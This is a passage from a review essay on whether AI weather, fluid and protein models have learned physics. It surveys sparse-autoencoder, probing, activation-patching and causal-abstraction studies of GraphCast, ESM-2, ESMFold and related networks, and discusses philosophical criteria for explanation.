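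The five strange formulas show that the predictions do not follow Newton's law, but they do not show that the network contains five laws of its own. Symbolic regression returns the best formula it can find even when the predictions are mostly noise. The test also involves further training, so it measures what the network can easily learn next. The original network might have calculated accelerations in a form that the new task did not use.

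Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace part of the failure to the rounding of coordinates. The network starts by treating the 7,000 values as unrelated symbols, so it has to learn which ones are close together in space. A linear probe recovered the coordinates from the trained network's symbol vectors with an R² of only 0.86. Liu and colleagues argue that this distortion kept the network from calculating distances reliably. But the network's accurate predictions suggest that its later layers had better information about position than the R² implies.

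They then trained transformers on unrounded coordinates and found that what the networks represented depended on how many past positions they could use. With 100 positions, linear probes recovered the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two, the probes recovered the force almost perfectly (about 0.999) and the ellipse less well (about 0.9). Liu and colleagues call the first kind of network Keplerian, because it fits a curve to the past positions, and the second Newtonian. The Keplerian networks predicted more accurately, so a network without Newton's law can still be the better forecaster.

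This evidence comes from probes alone, and with two positions the force is hard to avoid. For a planet of unit mass at position **r**,

**r**(t + Δt) ≈ 2**r**(t) − **r**(t − Δt) + **F**Δt²

The force is roughly a weighted sum of the two inputs and the correct output. If a late layer holds all three, a linear probe will find the force there, whether or not the network calculated it as a separate step. A better test would change the force in the hidden state and check whether the predicted next position of the planet shifts by the right amount.

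### Many partial rules in place of one algorithm

A network may also not use a single method. Vafa and colleagues summarise Nikankin and colleagues (2024) as finding that a language model handles mathematical tasks with "bags of heuristics" instead of one coherent procedure. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald cite the same research to warn that Walrus may reach correct answers in ways that do not resemble human reasoning.

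For example, a network could compute 47 + 86 with one component that favours answers from 130 to 139 and another that favours answers ending in 3. Neither component adds the numbers, but 133 is the only answer that both favour. If a researcher disabled the second component, the network would still give an answer in the 130s, but often with the wrong last digit. A procedure that adds digit by digit and carries the one would fail differently.

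In a fluid solver, a good place to look for a general method would be the way the network moves a pattern with the flow. Over a time Δt, a flow of speed u carries a pattern a distance uΔt, and a general method works for any u. A network could instead have one component that shifts patterns by one grid cell at speeds near 1 and another that shifts them by two cells at speeds near 2. It would be accurate at those speeds, but at a speed of 1.5 it might mix the two results and turn one narrow peak into two lower ones, instead of moving the whole peak by one and a half cells as a general method would.

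Activation patching could reveal the same thing from inside the network. A researcher would disable one component and measure how much the error grows at many speeds. Growth at all speeds suggests a shared method, while growth only in a narrow band suggests a rule that covers just those speeds. Mirror images provide another test, because the Navier–Stokes equations apply equally to a flow and its reflection. If a network relies on different components for the two, it has learned the same physics separately for each.

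Conventional solvers also have separate rules for separate cases, so finding such rules in a network is not enough to show that it uses a bag of heuristics. An upwind scheme uses the left neighbour when the flow comes from the left and the right neighbour when it comes from the right. These two rules cover every speed in one dimension. A network that relies on partial rules of the kind described here needs more of them for each new range of conditions and has none for conditions outside its training data.

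Rosenfeld and Sonnewald found no consistent features for similar whorls in Walrus. Partial rules could explain this, but the autoencoder could also have split one shared direction among several features. A researcher could test between these explanations by taking two similar whorls that activate different features and swapping the parts of the latent state that those features describe. If Walrus handles both whorls with the same computation, the forecasts should barely change.

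## What biological models show by comparison

Researchers trained sparse autoencoders on protein models before training them on GraphCast, and have since run several controls and interventions on protein models that no one has yet run on weather models. Their work also raises the question of whether a model that predicts a protein's shape has learned the forces that fold it, which is much like the question of whether GraphCast has learned the equations of motion.

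Biological foundation models fall into three main groups. Protein language models such as ESM-2 learn to predict hidden amino acids, or residues, from the rest of the protein chain, as *Trainable subnetworks reveal insights into structure knowledge organization in protein language models* explains. Genome models such as Evo 2 predict the next base in a stretch of DNA. Single-cell models such as Geneformer and scGPT learn from measurements of each gene's activity in individual cells.

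Biologists have good labels for binding sites, protein domains (parts that fold as a unit) and exons (stretches of a gene that end up in the finished RNA). Each begins and ends at definite positions, and curators have recorded many of them in public databases. Flow structures have no such edges. Suppose a vortex's vorticity falls off with distance r from its centre as exp(−r²/a²). If one researcher draws the edge at half the peak vorticity and another at a tenth, the second researcher's outline encloses 3.3 times the area of the first's.

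### Matching protein features to a catalogue

Simon and Zou (*InterPLM*, 2024) trained autoencoders on all six layers of a small version of ESM-2. The model has 320 neurons per layer, and each autoencoder has 10,240 features. They compared these features with 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, the curated part of the main protein database. They counted a feature as matching a concept if its F1 score was above 0.5 both on the 25,000 proteins used to select it and on another 25,000.

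| Measure | Single neurons | Sparse features | Sparse features, model with shuffled weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches in the best layer | 46 | 2,548 | 0 |
| Distinct concepts matched | 15 | 143 | 0 |

Simon and Zou take the first two columns as strong evidence of superposition. The raw counts exaggerate the difference because there are 32 times as many features as neurons; 14% of neurons and 25% of features match a concept. The increase from 15 concepts to 143 is more convincing, although a larger dictionary also has more chances to match each concept.

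The last column shows a quantitative control that is still missing for GraphCast's cyclone feature. Simon and Zou shuffled the values within each of ESM-2's weight matrices, which keeps each matrix's mean and variance, and trained new autoencoders on the shuffled model. None of the new features matched a Swiss-Prot concept, such as a binding site or domain, so features for those concepts depend on the trained weights. Hundreds did match a single type of amino acid, but that information is already in the input.

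Their F1 scores are not comparable with those for cyclones. Precision counts residues, but recall counts domains, so a feature finds a domain if it is active on a single residue in it. One feature was active on two positions in each of 45 enzymes of the same type. Its recall was 0.011 by the usual count and 1.0 by theirs. A cyclone feature that finds 48 of 100 cyclone nodes, with 52 false alarms, has an ordinary F1 of 0.48. If the 48 nodes included at least one from every storm, the protein version would give

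F1 = 2 × 0.48 × 1 / (0.48 + 1) = 0.65

The protein scoring method makes sense when a label covers a large region and a feature responds to one part of it. Researchers could score storms this way too, but they should report both figures.

Other studies of ESM-2 reached the same main result. Gujral, Bafna and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse autoencoders uncover biologically interpretable features in protein language model representations*, found sparse features easier to interpret than neurons in every autoencoder they trained. According to MIT News, they expanded 480 neurons to about 20,000 and used an AI assistant to analyse the result. Some features corresponded to particular protein families, and others to functions such as the perception of smell and taste. Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, conclude that ESM-2 represents a protein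 with a mixture of generic and family-specific features. Linear probes on these features also recovered known sequence patterns that affect a protein's stability under heat and its location in the cell.

Fewer than 20% of the features in *InterPLM* match a Swiss-Prot concept, so Simon and Zou had a language model describe 1,200 features and then predict how strongly each would respond to new proteins. The median correlation between predicted and actual responses was 0.72. But *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that a description can sound coherent and still be demonstrably false. For example, it might refer to a motif at one end of the chain when the feature is also active at the other end. The study therefore turns each description into a prediction that could be proved wrong.

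A feature's apparent errors can also turn out to be correct. One feature in *InterPLM* activates on a short motif called the Nudix box. It activated strongly on a protein that lacked this label in Swiss-Prot but had it in another database. Researchers could similarly check a cyclone feature's apparent false alarms against a second set of storm records.

Simon and Zou also tested whether ESM-2's predictions depend on some of the features. Collagen, the main protein of skin and tendon, has the amino acid glycine at every third position, and three features respond to this repetition. Simon and Zou took a short sequence with one glycine and a hidden residue three places later, then strengthened these features only at the glycine. The predicted probability of glycine rose at the hidden position as well. Strengthening three general glycine features changed the prediction only at the position where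 they were strengthened, so the effect at the hidden position is specific to the periodic features and not a general result of steering towards glycine.

The experiment also shows that a correct prediction may need very little physics. Collagen has this pattern because three chains wind tightly around one another and only glycine is small enough to fit on the inside. But ESM-2 can predict the next glycine from the repetition alone.

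### Genomes, cells and tests in the laboratory

Sparse features have advantages in genome models too. *Interpreting Genomic Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders* compared sparse features from Evo 2 with annotations of the human genome. The features were more interpretable than the model's raw latent values in 42 of 55 tests, and in 26 of these the F1 score was above 0.7.

A feature that looks convincing on some data may still fail on other data. Evo 2's developers linked one feature to prophages, which are viral DNA embedded in bacterial genomes. *LAMBDA*, an independent benchmark, found that the feature marked prophages cleanly in some genomes but was noisy or active on unrelated DNA in others. As a detector, the feature scored an average of 0.636, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, compared with 0.680 for a neural classifier that also used Evo 2.

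*Dissecting and Steering Cell Identity in a Single-Cell Foundation Model* found that about 64% of sparse features and 34% of raw activations in the single-cell model AIDO.Cell had significant links to known gene functions. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Features in Single-Cell Foundation Models* found both biological and technical signals in three other models. A weather model could similarly have features for changes in the observations used to produce ERA5.

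Biologists can go beyond labels by changing a living cell. Suppose genes A and B are usually active together. A may switch on B, or a third gene may switch on both. Silencing A lowers B's activity only in the first case. But a model trained on undisturbed cells could predict B from A equally well in both cases.

Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, used this difference to test Geneformer and scGPT. The two models' features, more than 107,000 in all, were well organised by biological pathway and function. Kendiukhov then compared them with experiments that silenced individual genes. For only three of 48 transcription factors (proteins that switch other genes on or off) did the features respond specifically to the factor's known targets. Adding data from several tissues raised this to five. A test with a 5% false-positive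 rate would pass two or three of the 48 by chance. The models seem to have learned which genes act together, but very little about which genes control which.

Other laboratory data support a link between features and function. In a deep mutational scan, biologists make thousands of variants of a protein and measure how well each works. *Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* found that a variant tended to lose more function when it silenced features at more positions. The autoencoders were not trained on the scans. This result is stronger evidence than a match with a database, but residues that evolution has conserved are also more likely to matter to a protein, so the features should have to predict more than a simple measure of conservation does.

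### Co-evolution or an energy function

Two residues that touch in a folded protein constrain each other's evolution. If a mutation makes one of them larger, the protein may work only if the other becomes smaller. Over many generations the two positions therefore change together, and researchers can predict which residues touch by comparing related sequences. A common statistical model assigns a sequence x the probability

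P(x) ∝ exp[Σ h_i(x_i) + Σ J_ij(x_i, x_j)]

where h_i describes which residues are common at position i and J_ij describes which pairs tend to occur together. Physics instead gives a probability for each shape r that a given sequence can take:

P(r | x) ∝ exp[−E(r, x)/kT]

Here E is the energy, T the temperature and k a constant. The two formulas look alike, but the J's describe one family of proteins, while the physical laws that determine E apply to all proteins. For example, opposite charges attract each other in any protein, whether or not related proteins have charges at the same positions.

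The evidence suggests that protein language models rely mainly on co-evolution. Zhang, Wayment-Steele and colleagues (2024) examined how changing the residue at one position affects ESM-2's predictions at others. The pattern resembled the pairwise couplings (J) of a simple statistical model. ESM-2 also recovered contacts between residues best when it received short windows of sequence around them, which suggests that it stores pairs of motifs that belong together. Simon and Zou cite this work as evidence that such models mainly learn evolutionary patterns and not fundamental physics. The family-specific features that Adams and colleagues found fit this view, though a model could recognise protein families and also represent some chemistry.

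Roney and Ovchinnikov (2022) argued that AlphaFold, which is trained on protein structures to predict them, has learned an approximate energy function. AlphaFold normally receives an alignment of related sequences. They left out this alignment, gave the model candidate structures for a protein, and found that its confidence ranked the candidates accurately. They propose that AlphaFold uses co-evolution to find the right region of a vast space of shapes, and that the learned energy function can then guide it to the best structure.

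The two findings are compatible because ESM-2 is trained only on sequences, while AlphaFold is also trained on structures. But ranking structures well doesn't show that a model calculates forces, because the model could also give high scores to realistic candidates by learning which arrangements are common in known proteins. Researchers have to examine a structure predictor's internal computations to tell which method it uses.

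### Inside the structure predictors

In *Two Stages of Folding*, Lu, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) did this for three models: ESMFold, which starts from ESM-2's latent vectors; OpenFold, a copy of AlphaFold2; and Boltz-1, which resembles AlphaFold 3. Each has a "folding trunk" of about 48 blocks that keeps one vector for every residue and one for every pair of residues.

The researchers first transplanted latent vectors between proteins. The donor contained a hairpin (two side-by-side strands joined by a tight turn) and the target had helices in the same place, or the reverse. Replacing both the residue vectors and the pair vectors in all 48 blocks produced the donor's shape in about 40% of roughly 10,000 trials. The researchers then repeated the successful cases, replacing one kind of vector in one block at a time. Transplanting residue vectors worked mainly in the first eight blocks,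 while transplanting pair vectors became effective only around block 25. Blocking the path from residue vectors to pair vectors in the early blocks kept the transplanted information from reaching the pair vectors.

Next they looked for the chemical information that passes along this path. They subtracted the average vector for negatively charged residues from the average for positively charged ones and used the difference as a charge direction. Pushing the vectors of two neighbouring helices towards opposite charges in the early blocks turned some of these pairs into hairpins in all three models. Giving both strands of an existing hairpin the same charge moved them about 10 ångströms apart, roughly twice the normal distance between facing residues. The distance changed smoothly with the strength of the push.

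This is the best evidence so far that a structure predictor uses a physical quantity in a physically sensible way, but it is not yet evidence of an energy function. Natural hairpins often have opposite charges on facing strands, so a model that had only learned this pattern would also bring opposite charges together. The direction may also represent side-chain length, because two of the three positive residues, lysine and arginine, have longer side chains than the two negative ones. Glutamate and glutamine would make a better comparison, because they have almost the same shape but only glutamate is charged.

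The size of the response would be a further test. The energy of two charges q₁ and q₂ at a distance r is proportional to q₁q₂/r, so doubling both charges should make the interaction four times as strong. A smooth response is compatible with this law and many others. Some altered structures also had overlapping atoms or broken chains, which a good energy function should penalise heavily, although the interventions may have pushed the models outside the range in which they work well.

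In the late blocks, linear probes recovered the distance between residues from the pair vectors with an R² of about 0.9. Moving the pair vectors along the probe's direction also produced hairpins. This shows that the output depends on the distances, but it doesn't show how the model found them. However, the shift was 20 times the natural standard deviation. We would also expect geometry to be easy to read from the trunk's states, because ESMFold's training includes losses on them.

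*Structure, Not Sequence* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) measures what ESMFold's trunk adds to ESM-2. It compares a probe trained on ESM-2's last layer with one trained on the same layer plus sparse features from the trunk. The table gives each probe's AUROC.

| Property | ESM-2 alone | With trunk features |
|---|---|---|
| Two residues are in contact | 0.636 | 0.954 |
| Two strands run in the same or opposite directions | 0.873 | 0.959 |
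| Residue binds metal | 0.978 | 0.992 |
| Residue is part of an active site | 0.978 | 0.984 |
| Residue is buried inside the protein | 0.827 | 0.827 |

The trunk helps with relations between residues but hardly at all with properties of single residues. ESMFold's pair vectors start with only positions in the chain, and everything else in them comes from ESM-2's residue vectors, so the trunk can't add information about contacts beyond what ESM-2 supplies. It puts this information into a form that a simple probe can read, which it could do using either stored motifs or physics.

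Liu and colleagues also traced which features influence which in later blocks. They report that known biochemistry supports about 73% of these connections. One supported connection leads from leucine to contact between distant parts of the chain, which makes sense because leucine tends to be buried in the protein's core. They rejected a connection from glycine and histidine to the bonds between cysteines. Plausible explanations are easy to find, so the 73% should be compared with the rate for features paired at random. When Liu and colleagues removed a feature, the later feature connected to it changed 1.42 times as much as it did after a control edit of matched size and direction. The control had about 70% of the effect, so these connections are real on average but not very specific.

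### What carries over to fluids and weather

A researcher could repeat Lu and colleagues' transplants in GraphCast with little change. They would record the latent vectors around a cyclone and insert them, one block at a time, at the same mesh nodes in a forecast for a calm day. The nodes should match because GraphCast's vectors also reflect their position on the mesh. The researcher could then see at which depth the inserted vectors are enough to produce a storm.

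The protein results also give a reason to examine GraphCast's edge vectors, which MacMillan and Ouellette left out. In ESMFold, Liu and colleagues classified 91% of the pair features as geometric, compared with 57% of the residue features. Differences in pressure between places drive the wind, so an edge vector, which belongs to a pair of nodes, is a natural place to compute the driving force. An autoencoder trained only on node vectors might find the wind but miss this computation.

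Lu and colleagues also ran the stitching test that would help compare GraphCast with Aurora, using a linear map to insert pair vectors from one model into another. In ESMFold's late blocks, vectors from ESMFold itself produced the donor's shape in up to 22% of cases, compared with about 15% for vectors from OpenFold and about 10% for those from Boltz-1. The models therefore share a usable code for geometry. As with weather models, this doesn't show that they share physics, because they were trained on many of the same known structures.

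Laboratory tests are harder to carry over to weather models. If a feature suggests that two residues attract each other, a biochemist can replace each one separately, then both together. Suppose each replacement alone makes the protein less stable by 1.0 kcal/mol, and the double replacement by 1.4. Independent effects would add up to 2.0, so the 0.6 difference is the strength of the interaction. To test a feature in GraphCast this way, researchers would have to make the changes in a numerical weather model and rely on its response being correct.

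Networks that model fluids are easier to check against the governing equations than networks that model proteins. In a simulated shear flow, a researcher can calculate every term of the Navier–Stokes equations at every grid point and check whether a network computes it. Physicists also know the laws that govern a protein's atoms, but no computer can come close to solving them exactly for a whole protein in water, so a proposed energy function can only be compared with approximations and measurements. The atmosphere lies between these two cases, because its large-scale motion follows known equations closely, but weather models have to approximate clouds, turbulence and other processes smaller than a grid cell.

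## What counts as a physical explanation of a network component

GraphCast has a sparse feature that tracks tropical cyclones, and moderately strengthening it produces stronger storms that remain in physical balance. Results like this suggest that the network has learned the physics, but reaching that conclusion requires further steps.

### From features to physics

Written out in full, the argument is:

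1. A feature is active where a physical concept applies, such as "tropical cyclone".
2. So the feature represents that concept.
3. Changing the feature changes the forecast as the concept would lead us to expect.
4. So the network uses the concept to make its forecasts.
5. The same is true of the other concepts that the forecast depends on.
6. A network that uses physical concepts relates them to one another as the laws of physics do.
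7. So the network has learned the physics.

A feature can be active where a physical concept occurs without representing that concept. It may respond to something else that occurs there, or the pattern may come from the input or the autoencoder. Successful steering doesn't prove that the network uses the feature either, since later blocks may repair an altered state.

The claim about other concepts generalises from a small and favourable sample. MacMillan and Ouellette describe about ten of their 4,096 features, and they looked for features that had regular cycles or matched known weather. They found no good feature for atmospheric blocking. Gu and Last found features that affect the forecast but follow the mesh instead of the weather.

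The weakest inference is from a network representing a physical concept to its having learned a physical law. A network could represent cyclones without having learned the physics that moves them. Suppose it detects a cyclone and then moves it the way storms at that latitude and season have usually moved. Its forecast would depend on the concept, and steering its activations along that concept would change the forecast. But the winds around a storm largely determine its path, so the forecast would go wrong whenever those winds were unusual.

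The conclusion that a network "has learned the physics" is also ambiguous. It could mean that the network's forecasts obey physical laws in ordinary weather, that they do so in any weather, or that the network's internal steps follow the equations. These claims need different evidence, and the first could be true without the other two.

### A cyclone or strong vorticity

MacMillan and Ouellette suspect that their cyclone feature, number 3243, might detect only strong vorticity at certain latitudes. If so, GraphCast may have no separate representation of a hurricane.

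The existing evidence doesn't settle whether the feature represents cyclones or only strong rotation. The feature is active in all the major ocean basins, including southern ones, where cyclones have negative vorticity, so it can't be a simple threshold on signed vorticity. But GraphCast receives latitude as an input, so the feature could still respond to any strong rotation that is cyclonic for its hemisphere. Liu, Li and colleagues' leading cyclone feature responded mainly to mature storms, but so would a vorticity threshold.

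To tell whether a component represents tropical cyclones or vorticity, researchers need cases of strong vorticity without a tropical cyclone. A tropical cyclone has a warm core and draws its energy from moist air over warm water. Other lows can rotate strongly at the same latitudes without either property.

| Observation | If the feature represents cyclones | If it represents strong vorticity |
|---|---|---|
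| A cold-cored low with as much vorticity as a cyclone | little or no activation | as active as in a cyclone |
| A storm with its input humidity lowered and its winds unchanged | activation falls | activation stays the same |
| A tropical depression with a warm core but weak rotation | some activation | little or none |
| Adding the feature's direction to a cold-cored low | the core warms and rain increases | the low rotates faster but keeps its cold core |

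The easiest test, which needs no intervention on the network, is to pair nodes inside cyclones with nodes outside them that have the same vorticity and latitude, then check whether the feature still distinguishes the two groups. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues made the same kind of comparison for the neutrino model PolarBERT, using only events of similar brightness. If the AUROC in GraphCast fell to 0.5 (chance level), vorticity and latitude would explain everything the feature detects. A value well above 0.5 would show that the feature responds to something more. The result may well fall in between, because nothing in GraphCast's training favours either definition.

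### What philosophers ask of an explanation

Researchers judge claims about network components by at least four standards: whether the component matches a named quantity, whether changing it controls the output, whether a proposed algorithm responds to interventions the way the network does, and whether the explanation predicts what happens in new conditions.

In *Making Things Happen* (2003), James Woodward holds that a causal explanation shows how the outcome would have been different if something else had been different. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but pushing the needle down by hand doesn't cause one, so the barometer reading doesn't explain the storm. Likewise, a feature that merely matches a physical quantity may not explain the network's output. Steering shows how the output changes under one intervention, while a tested account of the network's algorithm shows how it would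 change under many.

Testing under new conditions shows the range over which those answers hold. Woodward allows an explanation to hold over a limited range. The force of a spring is proportional to its stretch only until the spring deforms permanently, but within that range the rule explains the force. An account of GraphCast that holds only for ordinary weather could likewise be a real explanation, as long as researchers state that limit.

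In *Explaining the Brain* (2007), Carl Craver requires an explanation to show more than dependence. He describes a mechanism as parts whose organised activities produce a phenomenon. A part belongs to the mechanism if changing it changes the phenomenon and bringing about the phenomenon changes the part.

Feature 3243 meets both conditions for forecasting cyclones. Rescaling it changes the forecast storm, and it activates when GraphCast is given weather that contains a cyclone. The most influential mesh-locked feature meets only one condition. Removing it damages the forecast, but it is active in the same places whatever the weather. This makes it more like a computer's power supply, which every calculation needs but which has no specific role in any of them.

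Craver's conditions don't determine what a part represents, since feature 3243 would meet them under either label. They also don't cover how the parts are organised. Without a circuit for the cyclone feature, we have at most a sketch of a mechanism with one part identified.

### Causal abstraction, exactly and by example

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that in one sense we already know why a network makes its predictions, because we know every weight and activation. But we lack an account that is simpler and still true of the network. Their theory defines when an account meets both conditions.

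Let L be the network and H the proposed algorithm. Both are causal models, which means sets of variables with a rule for calculating each one from the others. A map τ translates a complete state of L into values for H's variables. Another map, ω, translates interventions on L into interventions on H. H is an exact transformation of L if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

τ(state of L after i) = state of H after ω(i)

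Intervening on the network L and translating the result must therefore give the same answer as translating the intervention and applying it to the algorithm H. Both maps must also cover every part of H they are meant to describe, and adding to an intervention on L must never remove anything from the matching intervention on H. In a constructive causal abstraction, each variable of H also has its own separate group of variables in L. Features that share neurons don't fit this directly, so Geiger and colleagues first allow a reversible change of coordinates that lets each direction count as a variable.

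Vorticity provides a small example. Take a point with four neighbours 28 km away, and let E, N, W and S be the wind at each neighbour in the anticlockwise direction around the point. The grid formula for vorticity then becomes

ω = (E + N + W + S) / 56,000

Here ω is the vorticity, not the map. One possible algorithm first computes P = E + W, the contribution from the northward wind, and Q = N + S, the contribution from the eastward wind. It then divides P + Q by 56,000.

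Suppose a network copies the four winds into four hidden neurons and computes the vorticity from them in its last layer. Let P correspond to the E and W neurons and Q to the N and S neurons, and let τ add the two values in each pair. If the winds are E = 3.0, W = 2.6, N = 1.4 and S = 1.4 m/s, the vorticity is 8.4/56,000, or 0.00015 per second.

The standard test is an interchange intervention, a form of activation patching that takes the replacement values from a different input. Suppose that E is 1 and W is −1 in a second weather input, so P is zero. Replacing P with this value makes the algorithm predict (0 + 2.8)/56,000, or 0.00005. Replacing the values of the E and W neurons with those from the second input makes the network output 0.00005 too. The algorithm passes because its prediction matches the network's output for every such swap.

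A second network has the same four neurons but also receives the height of the pressure surface, and it computes the vorticity from that height using geostrophic balance. In balanced weather, its output is almost the same as the first network's, and a linear probe can read P from its neurons perfectly. But swapping the E and W neurons doesn't change its output, which stays at 0.00015. The algorithm therefore fails as an explanation of this network, even though it matched a named quantity and predicted the output well in ordinary weather.

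*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that, in practice, researchers aim only for approximate causal abstraction in large networks. Geiger and colleagues measure how closely an algorithm matches a network by how accurately it predicts the results of interchange interventions. For a continuous output such as wind, a researcher would use the average prediction error instead.

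A first test on GraphCast could use the motion of a storm. The algorithm would be

displacement = speed of the surrounding wind × 6 hours

A researcher would look for the part of the latent state that represents the surrounding wind and replace its values with those from another day. If the wind that day was 10 m/s instead of 5, a network that uses the wind to move the storm should predict that it travels about 216 km in six hours instead of 108. A network that relies on typical past tracks would leave the storm's path unchanged, so the test directly checks whether the network applies a physical law to the wind it represents.

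### Several explanations can pass the same test

The vorticity example also shows a problem, because a second algorithm passes every swap on the first network. This algorithm pairs the winds differently, computing E + N and W + S before adding them, and its two variables are matched to those pairs of neurons. Neither algorithm is a simplified version of the other. The network adds all four winds in one step, so both algorithms include intermediate sums that it never computes separately.

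Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks trained on simple logical functions and small enough to search thoroughly. They found that several circuits could reproduce one network's behaviour, a single circuit could have several interpretations, and more than one algorithm could pass the causal tests. Passing such a test therefore doesn't show that an explanation is the only one.

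*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter et al., 2025) proves that if the map between network and algorithm can be any function, then under fairly general conditions almost any algorithm can be matched to any network. As with powerful probes, a sufficiently complicated map can perform the algorithm's computation itself if the hidden state still distinguishes all the inputs. In one experiment, such maps perfectly matched an algorithm to language models with random weights, which could not perform the task.

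One reply is to allow only simple maps, such as rotations of the latent space. This rules out the most extreme cases, but the result then depends on the linear representation hypothesis. An algorithm could fail the test just because the network represents the algorithm's variables nonlinearly. Running the same test on a network with random weights also helps here.

Another reply is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique. A physicist can explain a pendulum's speed using forces or using energy, and both accounts correctly predict what a longer string would do. This reply is fair when the explanations are compatible. The two ways of pairing the winds are compatible because a more detailed description with four separate winds contains them both. Their differences suggest that the tests were too coarse, and changing one neuron at a time would reveal the finer structure. But the choice matters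 when two explanations predict different storm tracks in unusual weather, because they can't both be right.

### Whether conservation laws and symmetries settle the choice

Physics provides constraints on explanations that language does not. The laws of fluid motion have no preferred direction, so one could require an explanation to respect rotations. If we rotate the grid by 90 degrees, east becomes north and north becomes west. The pairs E + W and N + S then swap places, but E + N becomes a different pairing, N + W. Symmetry therefore favours the algorithm that separates the northward and eastward winds.

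Symmetry doesn't single that algorithm out, because adding all four winds at once is just as symmetric. A trained network also doesn't have to follow the symmetry in its internal steps. GraphCast receives latitude and longitude, and its mesh is unchanged only by certain rotations, so it could compute vorticity differently in different places.

*Evaluating Dynamical Fidelity Through Predictive Structure in Physical Representations* (Lassen, Thomson and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about whole models. It considers the set of all dynamics that satisfy a given list of physical requirements. Adding a requirement can only shrink this set, but unless the requirements identify the dynamics completely, the set may still contain dynamics that are far from the true ones.

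Dye carried along a periodic channel at speed c makes this concrete:

∂s/∂t = −c ∂s/∂x

The total amount of dye stays constant, and the equation is the same at every point, whatever the speed c. If the true speed is 10 m/s, a model that moves the dye at 12 m/s still satisfies the conservation law and the symmetry, but after a day its dye is 173 km too far along. The balance checks on Hurricane Ida have the same limit, because a balanced storm can still be in the wrong place or strengthen at the wrong rate.

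### What tests of behaviour add

Researchers can test whether a model responds correctly to new conditions without looking inside it. In *Dynamical Tests of a Deep Learning Weather Prediction Model*, Hakim and Masanam (2024) tested Pangu-Weather, a transformer trained on ERA5, in this way. They started from an atmosphere averaged over many years, a smooth state unlike any real day in the training data, and disturbed it in four ways.

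In Hakim and Masanam's tests of a weather model, a steady source of heat in the tropics produced the pattern of winds and waves that theory predicts. A disturbance in the winter jet stream grew into a realistic cyclone with fronts. When the researchers changed only the height of a pressure surface, the winds adjusted towards balance within hours. Weak lows over the subtropical Atlantic developed into hurricanes if they started out strong enough, but not when the researchers removed the moisture. Hakim and Masanam conclude that the model encodes realistic physics.

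This is some of the best evidence for that view, because a model that only recalled similar days would have few to recall. The moisture result is especially relevant to the cyclone feature, since strong rotation alone was not enough for a hurricane to form. However, the experiments compare one model's responses with known patterns, and a model can reproduce those patterns but still fail other tests, such as Selz and Craig's test for the butterfly effect.

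The evidence from extreme weather is less favourable. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) trained several versions of the weather model FourCastNet, removing all cyclones in categories 3 to 5, the strongest on the usual scale, from some of the training sets. The versions trained without these storms forecast ordinary weather about as well as the original but could not accurately forecast category 5 storms. A version trained with strong storms removed from only one ocean basin did better, and still had some skill in forecasting the strongest storms there.

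FourCastNet therefore transferred what it had learned about strong storms from one ocean to another, but did not extrapolate from weak storms to strong ones. A network that had learned the equations governing a storm's growth should have done both. The cause is also unusually clear, because the versions differed only in their training data.

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues found that HRES outperforms AI models on record-breaking weather. The AI models tended to underestimate how often records are broken and by how much, and their errors grew with the size of the record. This finding is harder to interpret because the errors could come from missing physics or from the training loss, which is typically lower for predictions near the average of the possible outcomes than for predictions of a record.

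Lassen and colleagues tested relationships that develop over several days. They used the Northern Annular Mode, an index of how strongly the winds circle the Arctic, at heights of about 16 to 20 km. They took 772 starting times with a near-neutral index from ERA5 winters since 1979. They then searched for earlier conditions, such as the strength of planetary waves, that predicted how the index would change next, and kept 672 combinations of these conditions. For each combination, they ran three AI models from the same starting times and compared the average change in the index with the change in ERA5.

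| Average over forecast days 6–10 | GraphCast | FengWu | Pangu-Weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in the average index, all conditions | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Error in the average index, strong negative shifts | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| Ordinary temperature error | 2.29 | 1.76 | 2.17 |

FengWu had the lowest temperature and wind errors at every lead time. It also tracked the index best for the first three days, but by day 10 it was the worst of the three models. A model can therefore have the lowest average forecast errors and still track a particular physical process less accurately than other models.

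The 672 combinations are far from independent tests, because they all draw on the same 772 starting times. Some of the conditions also describe up to 30 days of earlier weather, far more than the models receive. Lassen and colleagues acknowledge that a model may fail because it lacks this information, and that the relationships are predictive but not necessarily causal. Most of the winters also fall within GraphCast's training period, so the study provides better evidence about familiar conditions than about new ones.

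These studies name only AI models from 2022 and 2023, so they don't show whether newer models do better. Lower average errors in later models wouldn't show that either, as FengWu's results demonstrate.

Behavioural tests can show that a model fails on the strongest storms, and studies of its internal states could help explain why. A researcher could train a sparse autoencoder on activations from the version of FourCastNet trained without strong cyclones, then run that model on a category 5 storm. If the cyclone feature's activation stopped rising at the level it reaches for a category 2 storm, the limit would lie in how the network represents the storm. If the activation kept rising but the forecast wind did not, the limit would lie in a later step. The explanation would be most convincing if it predicted a failure before anyone had observed it.

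### New physics, caution or a different design

Researchers disagree about what to do next, and MacMillan and Ouellette are the most hopeful. They argue that GraphCast must contain a simplified model of the atmosphere, since it forecasts accurately with so little computation, and that studying how its features interact could reveal "truly novel physical pathways". They also think scientists may no longer have to choose between small models they can understand and large ones that forecast well.

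GraphCast must use some simplification to forecast with so little computation, but that simplification need not be physics. It could need less computation partly because it takes long time steps and partly because it relies on regularities of the present climate. A relation found inside the network would count as new physics only if it also held outside the network. Researchers would need to write it as an equation between measurable quantities and test it on observations or in a conventional model. Nobody has yet extracted such a relation from GraphCast.

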